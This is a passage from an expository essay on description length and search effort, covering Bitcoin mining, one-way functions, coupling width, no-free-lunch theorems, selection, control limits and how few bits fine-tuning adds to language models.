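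The hash is effectively a random number from 0 to 2²⁵⁶ − 1, as the Bitcoin Wiki explains. As far as anyone knows, the only way to find a winning number is to keep trying, and near misses don't help in choosing what to try next. A long run of failures doesn't bring success any closer either. EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Mining Difficulty Rises 7.61% as Weak Fees Pressure Miners* (2026) mentions a gap of 98 minutes before one block in November. With an average wait of ten minutes, a gap that long happens by chance about once in 19,000 blocks, or roughly every four months.

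Every 2,016 blocks, the network adjusts the threshold to keep the average near ten minutes. It expresses the threshold as a *difficulty*. At a difficulty of 1, a miner needs about 2³² hashes on average, which *bitcoin mining difficulty* (2026) gives as the original task, and the number of hashes rises in proportion to the difficulty. BTC Mining Markets' *Bitcoin Difficulty +7.61% at Block 977,760* (2026) puts the difficulty at 145.09 trillion from 27 November 2026. The expected number of hashes per block is therefore

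145.09 × 10¹² × 2³² ≈ 6.23 × 10²³ ≈ 2⁷⁹·⁰⁴.

Measured against blind guessing, a winning number is a 79-bit target. The November adjustment raised the difficulty by 7.61 per cent, which added 0.11 bits. A computer computing a million hashes a second would take about 20 billion years on average to find one.

But a winning number has a very short description if you already have the header. A program can try 0, 1, 2 and so on, and print the first number that passes the test. The header includes the threshold, so the program is the same length at every difficulty, even though the expected effort has grown 145-trillion-fold since the difficulty was 1.

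Constants matter again here, because a single winning number is only about 79 bits long and the instructions for SHA-256 take more space than that. The shortest way to specify one number is therefore to quote it. For 1,000 unrelated headers, quoting a winning number for each takes about 79,000 bits. The search program can print all of them, and it is far shorter than the list even if we allow 10,000 bits for its instructions.

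Description length alone is therefore a poor guide to the effort of mining. Kt is a better one because it adds the logarithm of the running time to the program's length, so a winning number counts as hard to find whether the program quotes it or searches for it. A program that quotes the number needs about 79 bits and almost no time. A program that searches for it has a fixed length but must compute 2⁷⁹ hashes, which again adds 79 bits, plus a few more for the steps in each hash.

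### One-way functions

All this assumes that SHA-256 has no shortcut. Nobody has proved this, but there is good practical evidence for it. Mining a new block earns 3.125 bitcoins, worth about $187,000 at the late-November price in BTC Mining Markets' review, yet nobody has published a method that does much better than trying one number after another.

Such puzzles are based on the idea of a *one-way function*, which is easy to compute and hard to reverse. It is fast to compute f(x) from x, but no fast method can take only f(x), for a random x, and find an input that produces it, except in a negligible share of cases. "Fast" means in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length.

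If one-way functions exist, short descriptions don't guarantee short searches, even when answers are easy to check. Given the output f(x) of a one-way function f, the phrase "the first input that gives this output" specifies a solution and is the same length for every x. A program can find that solution by trying all the inputs in order, but no method can usually find a solution in a reasonable time.

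In Bitcoin, the short program that prints the answer is slow. Silva proves that, if one-way functions exist, there is a family of targets that each have a program that is both short and fast, but every polynomial-time method fails to find such a program for almost all of them.

For example, a cryptographic generator can stretch a random 256-bit key into a million bits that look like coin tosses. A short program containing little more than the generator and the key can print them almost at once. As far as we know, someone trying to find such a program from the bits alone has no good alternative to trying about 2²⁵⁶ keys. The string is very simple for its length, but discovering this may be impossible in practice.

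Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. A proof would also show that P ≠ NP, which is also unproven and roughly means that some problems can't be solved quickly even though their answers can be checked quickly. But P ≠ NP might not imply that one-way functions exist, because it only means that every fast method fails on some cases, whereas a one-way function needs hard cases that can be generated at random.

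Yanyi Liu and Rafael Pass proved in 2020 that one-way functions exist if and only if a version of the description length K that limits programs' running time is hard to compute for more than a negligible share of random strings. So if it is feasible to recognise nearly all strings with short, fast programs, every function that is easy to compute is also easy to reverse, at least some of the time.

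Even a proof that one-way functions exist wouldn't guarantee that Bitcoin's puzzle is hard. The theory is about how the effort needed to invert a function grows as inputs get longer, but SHA-256 is a single function with a fixed-length output. It could have a shortcut even if other functions don't.

We can still prove, with a contrived example, that some targets have short descriptions but take enormously long to compute. There are fewer than 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ programs shorter than 10,000 bits, so at least one setting of the 10,000 switches has a Kt of 10,000 or more. Take the first such setting in binary order. It has a short description, because a short program can compute Kt for one setting after another until it finds this one. But by the definition of Kt, any program of up to 1,000 bits that prints this setting needs more than 2⁸⁹⁹⁹ steps. With fair coins as the baseline, this target is as small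 as "every switch down". It is also simple in Kolmogorov's sense, but nobody could ever compute it from its short description.

### How far a blind search could get

At the November difficulty, the Bitcoin network computes about 2⁹⁵ hashes a year. If the same machines could run and check programs as fast as they compute hashes, in a year they could try every program up to about 94 bits long, which is less than twelve characters of text.

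This limits how much support Levin search can give to Rogero's claim. For a searcher who tries programs in order and learns only whether each attempt succeeded, a 2,000-bit target is harder than a 200-bit one by a factor of about 2¹⁸⁰⁰, if the programs take similar time to run. But no such searcher will reach either target. People write novels, which take millions of bits to describe, in a year or two, so they can't be searching this way.

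## Searching with feedback

Novelists can judge one paragraph before writing the next, and a better first chapter improves the book even if the second is still bad. They therefore don't have to produce whole books at random and check whether each one is good. A search gets this kind of feedback from its *score*, the number it receives for each candidate it tries. In what computer scientists call the black-box setting, the score is the only information the search receives.

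### Partial credit

If the lock with twenty switches has a random code and shows only whether it is open, someone who never repeats a setting needs (2²⁰ + 1)/2 = 524,288.5 tries on average. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter, 2016) shows that the order of the tries does not affect this average.

Now suppose the lock has a display that shows how many switches are in the right position, but not which ones. You set all the switches down, read the display, and then flip the first switch. The number rises if that switch belongs up and falls if it belongs down. You do the same for the next eighteen. You can then work out the last switch from the first reading, so the lock opens on the 21st try at the latest.

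The code is the same in both cases, so the target's size and description length haven't changed. The display alone cuts the number of tries by a factor of about 25,000. On the lock with 10,000 switches, a random code takes about 2⁹⁹⁹⁹ tries on average without a display, while any code takes at most 10,001 with one, which is under three hours at one try a second.

### How many answers a search needs

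The display can't make the search arbitrarily short. To pick out one code from 2²⁰, a searcher needs 20 bits of information, so the number of answers has to be at least

bits needed ÷ bits per answer.

A display that shows a number from 0 to 20 has 21 possible readings, so each reading carries at most log₂ 21 ≈ 4.4 bits. Therefore, no strategy can identify every code with fewer than five readings. The true minimum is probably higher, because some readings are much likelier than others. The first is usually close to 10 and carries only 3.2 bits on average. Flipping one switch at a time is even less efficient, because each flip has two possible results and reveals at most 1 bit.

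A yes-or-no answer can also carry 1 bit, but only if both answers are equally likely. Twenty questions such as "Is the first switch up?" would identify the code. When someone tries a complete setting instead, the answer is almost certain to be no, so the first answer carries only about 0.00002 bits on average.

Description length also limits how quickly a search can succeed. Suppose a program makes no random choices and finds a target by trying candidates and reading their scores. Anyone with the program and a record of the scores can replay the search and print the target. The program and the record together are therefore a description of the target, which means that

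K(target) ≤ length of the search program + length of the record,

give or take a small constant. If each score takes b bits to record, the search needs at least about (K − L)/b scores, where L is the length of the search program. If the search learns only whether each candidate succeeded, the record shrinks to the number t of the successful try. Writing down t takes about log₂ t bits, so t has to be at least about 2ᴷ⁻ᴸ.

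A 100-bit search program that receives 1-bit scores needs at least about 1,000 scores to find a target with a 1,100-bit description, and at least about 2,000 to find one with a 2,100-bit description. If it learns only whether each try succeeded, it needs about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ tries for the first target and 2²⁰⁰⁰ for the second.

So part of Rogero's claim still holds when there is feedback. A complicated target needs more information than a simple one, unless the searcher already has some of that information. But the minimum amount of searching grows in proportion to the length of the description, whereas without feedback it doubles with every extra bit. A simple target can still take far longer than the minimum, as a winning number in Bitcoin does.

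### Coupling width

Many scores lie between the helpful display and the bare report of success or failure. They give partial credit only after the searcher gets several things right at once. Silva measures this with a quantity called *coupling width*.

From a given setting of the lock, a group of switches is coupled if changing only some of them never affects the score, but changing all of them in the right way improves it. The coupling width is the number of switches in the largest coupled group. In Silva's work, the switches are the open choices in a computer program, such as which operation to perform at a given step, and the score is how much of a target sequence the program reproduces.

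For an example, give each of the twenty switches a third position in the middle, which is never correct, and start with all of them there. Divide the switches into groups of w, from left to right. The score is the number of correct groups before the first group that contains a mistake. Nothing happens until all w switches in the first group are right, so the coupling width is w. For k switches and a random code, Silva proves that the best possible strategy takes an average of

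1 + (k/w)(2ʷ − 1)/2

tries. Each group has 2ʷ combinations of up and down, and a searcher who works through them makes (2ʷ − 1)/2 wrong guesses on average. There are k/w groups, and the final 1 is the try that gets everything right.

| Coupling width | Groups | Average tries for 20 switches |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 11 |
| 5 | 4 | 63 |
| 10 | 2 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 1 | 524,288.5 |

The code is a random 20-bit string in every row, so its description length is the same, but the effort varies by a factor of nearly 50,000.

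Silva also proves a general bound. Suppose each choice has d options, w choices are coupled, and m combinations of those choices improve the score. In the worst case, a search that sees only scores needs on the order of

(d − 1)ʷ / m

tries to make its first improvement. Until all w choices differ from their starting values, every try gets the starting score. That leaves (d − 1)ʷ combinations to go through, and the ones that work may be the last ones the search tries. With eight options per choice, ten coupled choices and one combination that works, the bound is of the order of 7¹⁰, or about 282 million tries.

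The bound applies only to searches that rely on the score. One of Silva's examples is a program that repeatedly doubles a number and then subtracts either 0 or 1, and the task is to recover the hidden choices between 0 and 1. Suppose the program starts with 5 and the hidden choices are 1, 0, 1. It goes from 5 to 9, then to 18, then to 35. In Silva's version, which does the arithmetic modulo a large prime, every wrong combination scores zero, so with twenty steps a search by score takes 524,288.5 tries on average. But anyone who can see the output can recover the choices with a little arithmetic. Three doublings without any subtraction would have turned 5 into 40. The output, 35, is 5 less than that, and 5 in binary is 101, which is the list of hidden choices. Searching by score is much harder because the score leaves out nearly everything useful in the output.

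A low coupling width doesn't guarantee an easy search, because Silva defines it from the starting point. Suppose the three-position lock gives one point for getting the first switch right and a second point only when all the others are right too. The coupling width at the start is 1, since changing one switch is enough to improve the score. But the other nineteen then have to be right together, which takes about 262,000 tries on average.

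Coupling width also depends on how the choices interact. Two choices interact if changing one alters the effect of changing the other. Silva proves that every pair in a coupled group must interact, so if no choice interacts with more than four others, the coupling width is at most five. If every choice affects the score independently, as on the lock with the display, the width is at most one.

The description length of a score does not predict its coupling width. A score that is 1 when all n switches are up and 0 otherwise takes a few words to describe, but its coupling width is n when every switch starts down. Silva also constructs a score whose shortest description takes around 2ⁿ bits but whose coupling width is 1, because flipping any single switch improves on the starting score.

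### Silva's conservation law

A searcher can sometimes avoid a wide coupling by restating the problem. If someone discovers that ten switches always move together, they can treat them as one. Silva's conservation law limits how much this can help. Let R be the pair of rules that translate candidates between the original problem and the new one, let s be the target sequence, and let N be its length. Then

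K(R) + log₂(tries still needed) ≥ [log₂(d − 1) / log₂ d] × K(s) − a term of order log N.

Each bit used to describe the new version can at most halve the number of remaining tries. Silva's programs have 54 options for each operation, which makes the factor in square brackets 0.995. If the target has a 1,000-bit description and the translation takes 600 bits, the search still needs at least about 2³⁹⁵ tries in the worst case, ignoring the last term.

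The law has many conditions:

- The search is for the operation in each slot of a program. It starts with every slot doing nothing and learns only from the score.
- The score records only whether a candidate reproduces the whole target.
- Exactly one combination of operations in the coupled slots succeeds, and describing it takes about as many bits as picking one candidate out of the whole search space.
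- No program with the same control structure and fewer working slots can produce the target.
- The control structure and the choice of registers (the program's storage places) add a number of bits of order log N at most.
- The number of choices in the new problem, the options for each choice and the length of the translation are at most polynomial in the size of the original.
- The translation preserves every score in both directions, and only a few extra bits are needed to locate the new coupled group from the old one.
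- The new problem also has exactly one combination that improves the score.
- The number of tries is the worst case over all scores with the same coupled group.

The third condition rules out simple targets hidden in large search spaces, where a clever restatement would be most useful. The trade-off is plausible for targets that meet the condition, and the replay argument gives a similar trade-off with fewer conditions. If a search learns only whether each try succeeded, the length of its program plus the logarithm of the number of tries must be at least about K(s). Silva's law also describes how far a restatement can shrink the coupled group.

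The paper is a November 2026 preprint by a single author, Silva, who acknowledges using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to help develop and check the proofs. The paper's lower bounds apply to the worst case, so a particular problem can be much easier.

Silva also tested a program-finding system on 3,914 candidate sequences, with a limit of ten minutes each. It found programs for 2,383 of them, but many were duplicates, and it solved only 606 of the 2,095 distinct sequences. Almost every search either succeeded well before the limit or ran out of time. In the four groups of sequences, only six searches failed after the slowest success but before the limit. An exponential barrier would produce such a gap, but so could the system's schedule, which runs different methods in a fixed order and gives some of them their own deadlines. Silva therefore makes no claim about the gap's width.

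Restricting the kinds of program a system considers can greatly reduce the search needed. Rule 30 is a simple rule for updating a row of black and white cells, and the colours of its central cell over time look random. The system found a 74.5-bit program for the first 500 of these colours. Trying every program up to that length would take more than 10²² tries, far more than one computer can manage in ten minutes. The system succeeded because it searched only certain kinds of program. Silva developed the system partly on Rule 30, however, so this success is weaker evidence than success on an unfamiliar sequence would be.

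### When every search does equally well

The display on the lock is useful because settings that differ by one switch have readings that differ by one. If someone shuffled the readings among all 1,048,576 settings, a reading of 19 would no longer mean that the code was one flip away.

In 1997, David Wolpert and William Macready proved the first *no-free-lunch theorems* for optimisation. If we average over every possible way to assign scores to candidates, all searches that never repeat a candidate do equally well. A search that always moves towards higher scores finds the highest one no sooner, on average, than a search that always moves towards lower scores. This is because, across all these assignments, the scores of the candidates already tried give no information about the scores of the rest.

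Christian Igel and Marc Toussaint later found that all searches do equally well by every measure of performance if and only if shuffling the scores among the candidates never changes the probability of an assignment of scores to candidates. Everitt and colleagues use this condition in their own proofs.

There are about 2 to the power of 3.4 million ways to shuffle the twenty-switch display's readings among the settings. Only 2²⁰ of these shuffles make every reading equal the number of switches that match some code. If all the shuffles are equally likely, finding the one setting with a reading of 20 takes 524,288.5 tries on average, the same as with no display. If 1,000 settings shared the top score, the average would fall to about 1,048, as it would without feedback.

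The theorem shows that feedback is useful only if the scores have some pattern and the search is suited to it. People sometimes use it to argue that no search method can be good in general, but that follows only if shuffled scores are as likely as orderly ones. There is rarely reason to believe this about a real problem. For example, an engineer who makes a bridge slightly thicker expects its strength to change slightly.

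### Good scores in a typical function

Nearly all possible assignments of scores have no pattern. Thomas English, in *Optimization Is Easy and Learning Is Hard In the Typical Function* (2000), argues that this makes good scores easy to find.

Suppose there are 2³² candidates, each with a 32-bit score. The full table of scores takes about 137 billion bits. The same counting argument that applies to the settings of a lock shows that hardly any such table has a description even 0.1 per cent shorter. If a short search program reads part of an incompressible table, the scores it reads must look random too. About half are in the top half of the range and about a quarter in the top quarter, because any large imbalance would make the table compressible.

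A searcher can therefore do well by trying candidates at random. A million random tries miss the top hundred-thousandth of scores only about once in 22,000 searches. English concludes that almost all functions are easy to optimise, and that the best policy is to try many candidates as fast as possible. The same lack of pattern makes these functions hard to learn, since no short program can predict the unseen scores much better than chance. A search program could beat random search on a particular patternless table only by containing information about that table, and English proves that a program can't supply much more information than its length.

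"Easy" here refers to reaching a good rank. The top hundred-thousandth of candidates is only a 17-bit target, and best-of-N sampling reaches it on any function, patterned or not. Each further bit doubles the number of tries. If only one of the 2³² candidates has the highest score, finding it takes about 2.1 billion tries on average. English's result doesn't make a target of thousands of bits reachable.

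According to English, the hardest functions are the simplest ones whose scores aren't all equal. They give one candidate a good score and all the others the same bad score, so any search has to check half the candidates on average. Computer scientists call such a function a *needle in a haystack*, and the lock that shows only whether it is open is an example.

This seems to reverse Rogero's claim, since the simplest scores are the hardest to optimise, but the comparison depends on what counts as success. Finding the best candidate in a patternless table with one highest score takes just as long as finding a needle. The patternless table is easier only if one of its many runners-up is good enough.

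### Averages that favour simple scores

Everitt and colleagues ask what happens if simple assignments of scores are more likely than complicated ones. They use a random program to generate the whole table of scores, so the table comes from the universal distribution.

When random programs generate the table of scores, some searches provably do better than others, provided there are enough candidates. To see why, compare two tables for n switches, each with only one good score. The first table gives that score to the setting with every switch down, and the second gives it to a random-looking setting. The tables are shuffles of each other, but the first has a short description whose length doesn't depend on n, while the second needs at least about n bits. Random programs therefore produce the first table more often, so the no-free-lunch theorem, which requires shuffled tables to be equally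 likely, doesn't apply. A searcher looking for a single good setting should try the simple settings first.

But the advantage is small, because a random program may place the needle at random. Suppose one random program in 2⁴⁰ does this on a lock with 100 switches. In those cases, any search takes about 2⁹⁹ tries on average to find the needle. Even if every other case were instant, the overall average would still be about 2⁵⁹ tries, or 600 million billion, and each extra switch would double it. Everitt and colleagues use this argument to prove that the average number of tries grows in proportion to the number of candidates, whatever strategy the searcher uses, including strategies that no computer could carry out.

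A second argument applies to searches that a computer can carry out, and it covers many other measures of performance. A short program can simulate the search on every possible table and print the one on which the search does worst. Describing that table takes only the search program and a few instructions, so the table has a fixed minimum probability, however many candidates there are. For a search program of 100 bits, that minimum is of the order of 1 in 2¹⁰⁰.

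These proofs do not rule out a search that is very fast in nearly every case. A method that takes ten tries except once in 2⁴⁰ cases, when it takes 2⁹⁹, averages about 2⁵⁹ tries, even though almost every search ends after ten. Everitt and colleagues say that the constants are likely to be tiny in practice and that there is little reason for pessimism.

More importantly, they conclude that description length alone can't determine how hard a function is to optimise, and they call for a new criterion without proposing one. The two versions of the twenty-switch lock show why. Describing either score takes the code and one short sentence, either "1 if the setting matches the code, otherwise 0" or "the number of switches that match the code". The descriptions are nearly the same length, but finding the code takes half a million tries with the first score and at most 21 with the second. Coupling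 width does distinguish them, at least when every switch starts out wrong, since it is 20 for the first score and 1 for the second.

### Natural selection

Natural selection also works through feedback, because the number of offspring an organism leaves depends partly on its genes. According to *On Non-Random Mating, Adaptive Evolution, and Information Theory*, Motoo Kimura was one of the first population geneticists to treat selection as a process that obtains information about the environment.

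Suppose only the fitter half of a large population breeds, and every offspring is an exact copy of one parent. After ten generations, only copies of the fittest 1/1,024 of the original genomes remain. That is 10 bits of optimisation, or one bit per generation. This does not show that selection this strong can never gain more than one bit per generation, because the example assumes exact copying.

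Sexual reproduction can make evolution faster. Suppose each genome has 10,000 sites, and each site is equally likely to be right or wrong at first. Fitness depends on the number of right sites, which averages 5,000 with a standard deviation of 50. The fitter half average about 5,040. If they mate at random and their genes mix thoroughly, their offspring also average about 5,040, with about the same spread as before, so the next round of selection can add another 40. After ten generations the average is about 5,400. The probability that a random genome has at least that many right sites is less than one in a million billion, so a typical member of the population now represents about 50 bits of optimisation.

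The paper on non-random mating credits David MacKay with the general result that recombination, the mixing of parents' genes, allows selection to gain information faster than asexual reproduction does. In the example, recombination works because offspring can inherit good sites from different parents. Selection can then improve thousands of sites at once, even though each individual survives or dies as a whole.

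Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, derive a limit that covers both sexual and asexual reproduction. They measure information as the KL divergence from the distribution that evolution would produce without selection. In the example, the genomes gain 10 bits in ten generations without sex and about 46 with it. If selection specifies n letters of DNA exactly, the genome contains 2n bits, because each letter has four possibilities. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, so it could hold at most 6 billion bits. Hledík and colleagues think the true amount is probably far lower, since much of the sequence is random to some degree.

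The measure applies at three levels: the whole population, including how common each genotype is; a single genome; and an organism's traits. The figure for a genome can't be larger than the figure for the population, and the figure for traits can't be larger than the figure for the genome. Any limit on the population's figure therefore also limits the other two.

They prove that the population's information grows in each generation by at most

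k × N × C bits,

where N is the size of the population and C is the cost of selection, which measures how far the choice of parents departs from a random draw. The factor k is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 if selection acts on both parents. The cost can't be arbitrarily high, because no organism can have more than a certain number of offspring.

One of their simulations has 40 individuals and a gene with two versions, one of which gives a 5 per cent fitness advantage. The cost of selection is highest, at about 0.0004 bits, when each version makes up about half the population. The whole population can therefore gain at most about 0.017 bits per generation, so it takes at least 58 generations to gain one bit.

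The limit is much higher for stronger selection in a larger population. If the fitter half of a million individuals breed, C is 1 bit, and the limit is a million bits per generation without sex or two million with it. The population in the earlier example was far below this limit. The limit is loose for a single genome because it covers every change selection can make to the population, including small shifts in how common each genotype is.

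Hledík and colleagues also find that selection gains and keeps information most efficiently when it acts weakly on each site. In the example with sex, ten generations raised the share of right sites only from 50 to 54 per cent, and the 46 bits came from small changes at 10,000 sites.

None of these limits depends on the target's description length. If all four letters would be equally likely at each site without selection, specifying a stretch of 1,000 letters takes 2,000 bits, whether the target is all A's or one particular random sequence.

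## What the searcher already knows

Some searchers have useful information before they get any feedback. *Hamlet* runs to about 180,000 characters, and a good compressor reduces English text to roughly 2 bits per character, so describing the play to someone who has never seen it takes about 360,000 bits. Someone with Shakespeare's collected works on the shelf only needs to know which of the roughly 37 plays it is, and 6 bits are enough to specify that.

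### The play and the catalogue number

If x is *Hamlet* and y is the collected works, the conditional description length K(x|y) is about 6 bits plus a short instruction for finding a numbered play in the book. Two inequalities connect it to the ordinary description length, where c is a constant that doesn't depend on x or y:

K(x|y) ≤ K(x) + c

K(x) ≤ K(y) + K(x|y) + c

The first holds because a program can ignore y, and the second because a program can print y and then use it to print x. Owning a copy of *Hamlet* doesn't make the text simpler, because the copy contains the 360,000 bits.

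The book helps even if it doesn't contain exactly the right text. Suppose you want a faulty edition of *Hamlet* with 100 misprints. Each misprint takes about 17 bits to locate and 5 bits to specify the wrong letter, so the faulty edition takes about 2,200 bits to describe to someone with a correct copy. In a passage that Grünwald and Vitányi quote, Kolmogorov similarly suggested that his measure could clarify how much information a translated novel contains relative to the original.

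A searcher who takes plays off the shelf in random order finds *Hamlet* on the 19th try on average. A searcher who runs random programs without the book needs about 2 to the power of 360,000 tries. With the book, *Hamlet* is also easier to hit than one particular jumble of 100 random letters, which takes 470 bits to specify. Rogero's claim compares complicated things with simple ones but doesn't mention what the searcher has to hand, and that can reverse the order. (A short conditional description still doesn't guarantee a quick search, as Bitcoin's winning numbers show.)

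### How much the language matters

A programming language can supply the same information as a book on the shelf. If it has a built-in command that prints any play by Shakespeare, *Hamlet* takes only a few bits to describe, even without y. The constant for switching between this language and an ordinary one is roughly the length of the collected works, about 5 million characters, or 10 million bits after compression. That is 0.1 per cent of the length of a string's shortest description if the description takes 10 billion bits, but nearly 30 times the length of *Hamlet*'s shortest description in the ordinary language.

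Suppose the description lengths of any string in the two languages never differ by more than c bits. If x takes over 2c bits more to describe than z in the first language, x also takes more bits to describe in the second, because changing languages can shorten x's description by at most c bits and lengthen z's by at most c. With a smaller gap, the order may flip. If two ordinary languages can each imitate the other with a million-bit program, the order is certain to stay the same only for gaps of more than two million bits, though real languages usually agree much more closely than this.

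### What a controller gains by looking

A searcher can also get information by observing the system it acts on. In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (1999), Touchette and Lloyd proved a limit on how much such observation helps a controller reduce disorder. They measure disorder by *entropy*, the average number of bits needed to record a system's state with the best code. Twenty switches set by coin flips have 20 bits of entropy, and a system in a known state has none.

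A blind controller acts without looking at the system, while a sighted one can choose its action after an observation. If X is the state before the action, Y the state after it and A the action, the limit is

H(X) − H(Y) ≤ B + I(X;A).

H is entropy, and B is the most entropy that any blind controller could remove. The last term is the *mutual information* between state and action, the number of bits by which learning the action reduces uncertainty about the state. So for each bit of information the controller uses, it can remove at most one bit of entropy beyond what a blind controller could.

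Touchette and Lloyd's simplest example amounts to a switch that is up or down at random, which a controller can flip or leave alone. A controller that can't see the switch achieves nothing, because a random switch is still random after a flip. A controller that looks first can flip the switch if it is down and leave it alone if it is up, so the switch is always up afterwards. The controller has used one bit of information, the switch's initial position, to remove one bit of entropy.

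*Proof Explained*, a later post about the theorem, goes through the argument. Take all the cases in which the sighted controller chooses one particular action. In those cases it does exactly what a blind controller would do if it always chose that action, so it removes at most B bits. Averaging over the actions gives

H(X|A) − H(Y|A) ≤ B,

where H(X|A) is the average entropy that remains in X once we know the action. Someone who doesn't know the action is at least as uncertain about the result, so H(Y) is at least H(Y|A). Therefore H(X) − H(Y) is at most B + H(X) − H(X|A), and H(X) − H(X|A) is the mutual information.

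A controller may use far more information than the limit requires. In an example from *Proof Explained*, a computer holds a random 5-bit string and changes it to 00000 if the controller guesses the string correctly. The controller sees the first four bits and always guesses that the fifth is 1. This lowers the entropy from 5 bits to 2.83, a drop of 2.17 bits. No blind controller can remove more than 1 bit, so the theorem implies that this controller used at least 1.17 bits of information, and it used 4.

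A controller must constantly observe some systems just to keep them steady. Touchette and Lloyd consider chaotic systems in which every available action magnifies small uncertainties. If the uncertainty doubles at each step, the controller needs at least one bit of information per step to stop it growing. Their longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, does not cover controllers that have memory or can learn, which it leaves to future work.

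### The fifty-bit password

Wentworth asked how many bits of optimisation a controller can gain from observing one bit, and conjectured that the answer was one. He measured optimisation by how much an onlooker could learn about the controller's goal from the outcome. By this measure, a controller that can bring about any of 2ᵏ outcomes on demand has k bits of optimisation.

The conjecture is false. *One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization* (dr s, 2023) argues that one bit of observation can unlock "arbitrarily many" bits of optimisation, and explains this with a lock. The world compares the first part of the controller's action with a password. If they match, it copies the rest of the action to the target.

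Suppose the password has 50 bits and the rest of the action is a message of a million bits. A controller that has to guess the password succeeds once in 2⁵⁰ tries, so on average about a billionth of a bit gets through per try. A controller that has seen the password gets all million bits through. Observing 50 bits therefore allows a million bits of optimisation, and a longer message would allow more. Real passwords work the same way, and dr s mentions bank accounts, safes and nuclear codes.

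This is consistent with Touchette and Lloyd, though it seems to contradict them, because their blind maximum B is larger than it looks. B is the most that a blind controller could remove from *any* starting distribution, including one in which the password never varies. Suppose the target starts with a million random bits, and a wrong password leaves them unchanged. If the password never varied, a blind controller could always type it and overwrite those bits, so B is already a million. A controller that sees the password removes only a million bits, which is within its limit of 1,000,050. As *Proof Explained* shows, B has to cover every starting distribution because the inequality would be false if it covered only the actual one.

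Another theorem, from *Do-Divergence*, avoids this generous baseline by comparing a controller with a blind copy that takes each action as often as the controller does but ignores what it observes. The KL divergence between the two distributions of outcomes can't exceed the mutual information between the controller's actions and its observations. The post applies this to Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that sorts gas molecules by opening and closing a tiny door. To gather n molecules on one side of a container, the demon needs at least n bits of mutual information between its actions and its observations.

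This theorem gives a much smaller number for the lock. For any given message, a controller that knows the password delivers it every time, while its blind copy delivers it once in 2⁵⁰ tries, so the KL divergence is 50 bits, as many as the controller observed. The password only lets the message through. The million bits in Wentworth's measure come from the controller's goal, which determines which message it sends.

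The password also relies on an existing lock. dr s models the world as a string of bits with reversible laws, so nothing in it can erase information. A lock that swaps two bits if two others match needs three logic gates. In a world of a million bits, each gate takes 60 bits to specify, 20 for each of its three positions. Each use of the lock also uses up two bits that somebody had to prepare in a known state.

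### How little further training can take

Trained language models also respond strongly to small inputs. Developers first *pre-train* a model to predict vast amounts of text, which sets its billions of adjustable numbers, called *parameters*. They then train it further to behave in particular ways. Several groups have measured how much information this second stage adds.

LoRA is a training method that leaves a model's original parameters unchanged and trains a small add-on. For each large table of parameters, the add-on has two thin tables, whose product is added to the large one. The width of the thin tables is called the *rank*. In September 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines published *LoRA Without Regret*, which compares LoRA with training every parameter. The researchers used *reinforcement learning*, rewarding the model for each correct answer to a maths problem, and LoRA did as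 well as full training even at rank 1. At that rank, the add-on for Llama-3.1-8B has 3 million parameters, compared with the model's eight billion.

Thinking Machines had expected this from counting the bits of information in the rewards. One run used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts at each. If each attempt provides one bit, for right or wrong, the run provides about 320,000 bits, far fewer than 3 million parameters can hold. The true figure is lower, because a reward carries less information when one result is more likely than the other. If the model is right nine times out of ten, each reward carries less than half a bit.

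Anyone who has the original model, the problems, the training program and its random seed can reconstruct the trained model from the record of rewards, by the replay argument for searches with feedback. That record takes at most about 320,000 bits, even when training changes all eight billion parameters.

In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) made the add-on much smaller. Their method, TinyLoRA, fixes a set of partly random changes to the model in advance, and training adjusts only how strongly they are applied. With 13 trained numbers of 16 bits each, the update takes 208 bits, or 26 bytes. They report that with this update, the accuracy of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct model rose from 76 to 91 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

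The size of that gain is doubtful, because their main table of results gives the same model 88.2 per cent before any training. The table covers a second experiment, in which they trained on harder problems and used six tests:

| Parameters trained | Size of the update at 16 bits each | GSM8K | MATH500 | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 88.2% | 64.6% | 40.3% |
| 13 | 208 bits | 91.8% | 74.6% | 50.1% |
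| 196 | 3,136 bits | 92.2% | 76.6% | 53.2% |
| All 7.6 billion | 122 billion bits | 91.7% | 78.2% | 55.2% |

On average, training 13 parameters gave about two-thirds of the gain from full training. The figures for the untrained and fully trained models come from an earlier paper, so differences in set-up may explain some of the gaps. The improvement on the harder tests is still large for an update that fits in a short text message.

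Thirteen 16-bit numbers have 2²⁰⁸ possible settings. If the baseline picks one at random, a setting as good as the trained one is at most a 208-bit target, and probably a much easier one, since many settings may work. In the GSM8K experiment, training went through 7,500 problems three times, with four attempts at each problem per pass, or 90,000 scored attempts. A blind search with that many tries would have almost no chance of finding a single setting out of 2²⁰⁸.

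The kind of feedback affected how large the update had to be. When Morris and colleagues trained the model to imitate written solutions instead, it reached only 83 per cent on GSM8K with a 13-parameter update. Imitation needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning. They hypothesise that a model trained by imitation has to absorb every detail of the examples, including those that don't help solve the problem, whereas rewards carry only information about success.

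However, the 208 bits don't include the code that turns 13 numbers into changes to the model. That code would take thousands of bits in an ordinary language, so for an update this small, the total description length depends mostly on the choice of language.

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, count more of the program. They define a task's complexity as the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on it, and its conditional complexity as the same length when the program can read a trained model's parameters. As with K, any program that reaches the score gives an upper limit. The programs are Python scripts, and their length includes any data or extra parameters they contain but not Python's libraries, which are treated as part of the language.

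They tested mathematical reasoning, translation and instruction following on three models with 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters. For some tasks, a program of 1.2 million bits, or 151 kilobytes, was enough for strong performance. They conclude that adapting a model to a task often takes only a few kilobytes.

### From the model or from nothing

These are all measurements of K(x|y), where y includes the pre-trained model. A 26-byte update doesn't show that school mathematics is simple, just as a short catalogue number doesn't show that *Hamlet* is simple. By the second inequality above, the trained behaviour can be described in at most about 122 billion bits for Qwen's original parameters, plus the update and some code. A far shorter program might produce the same behaviour, and none of the experiments gives a lower limit on the length of a description that doesn't rely on the pre-trained model.

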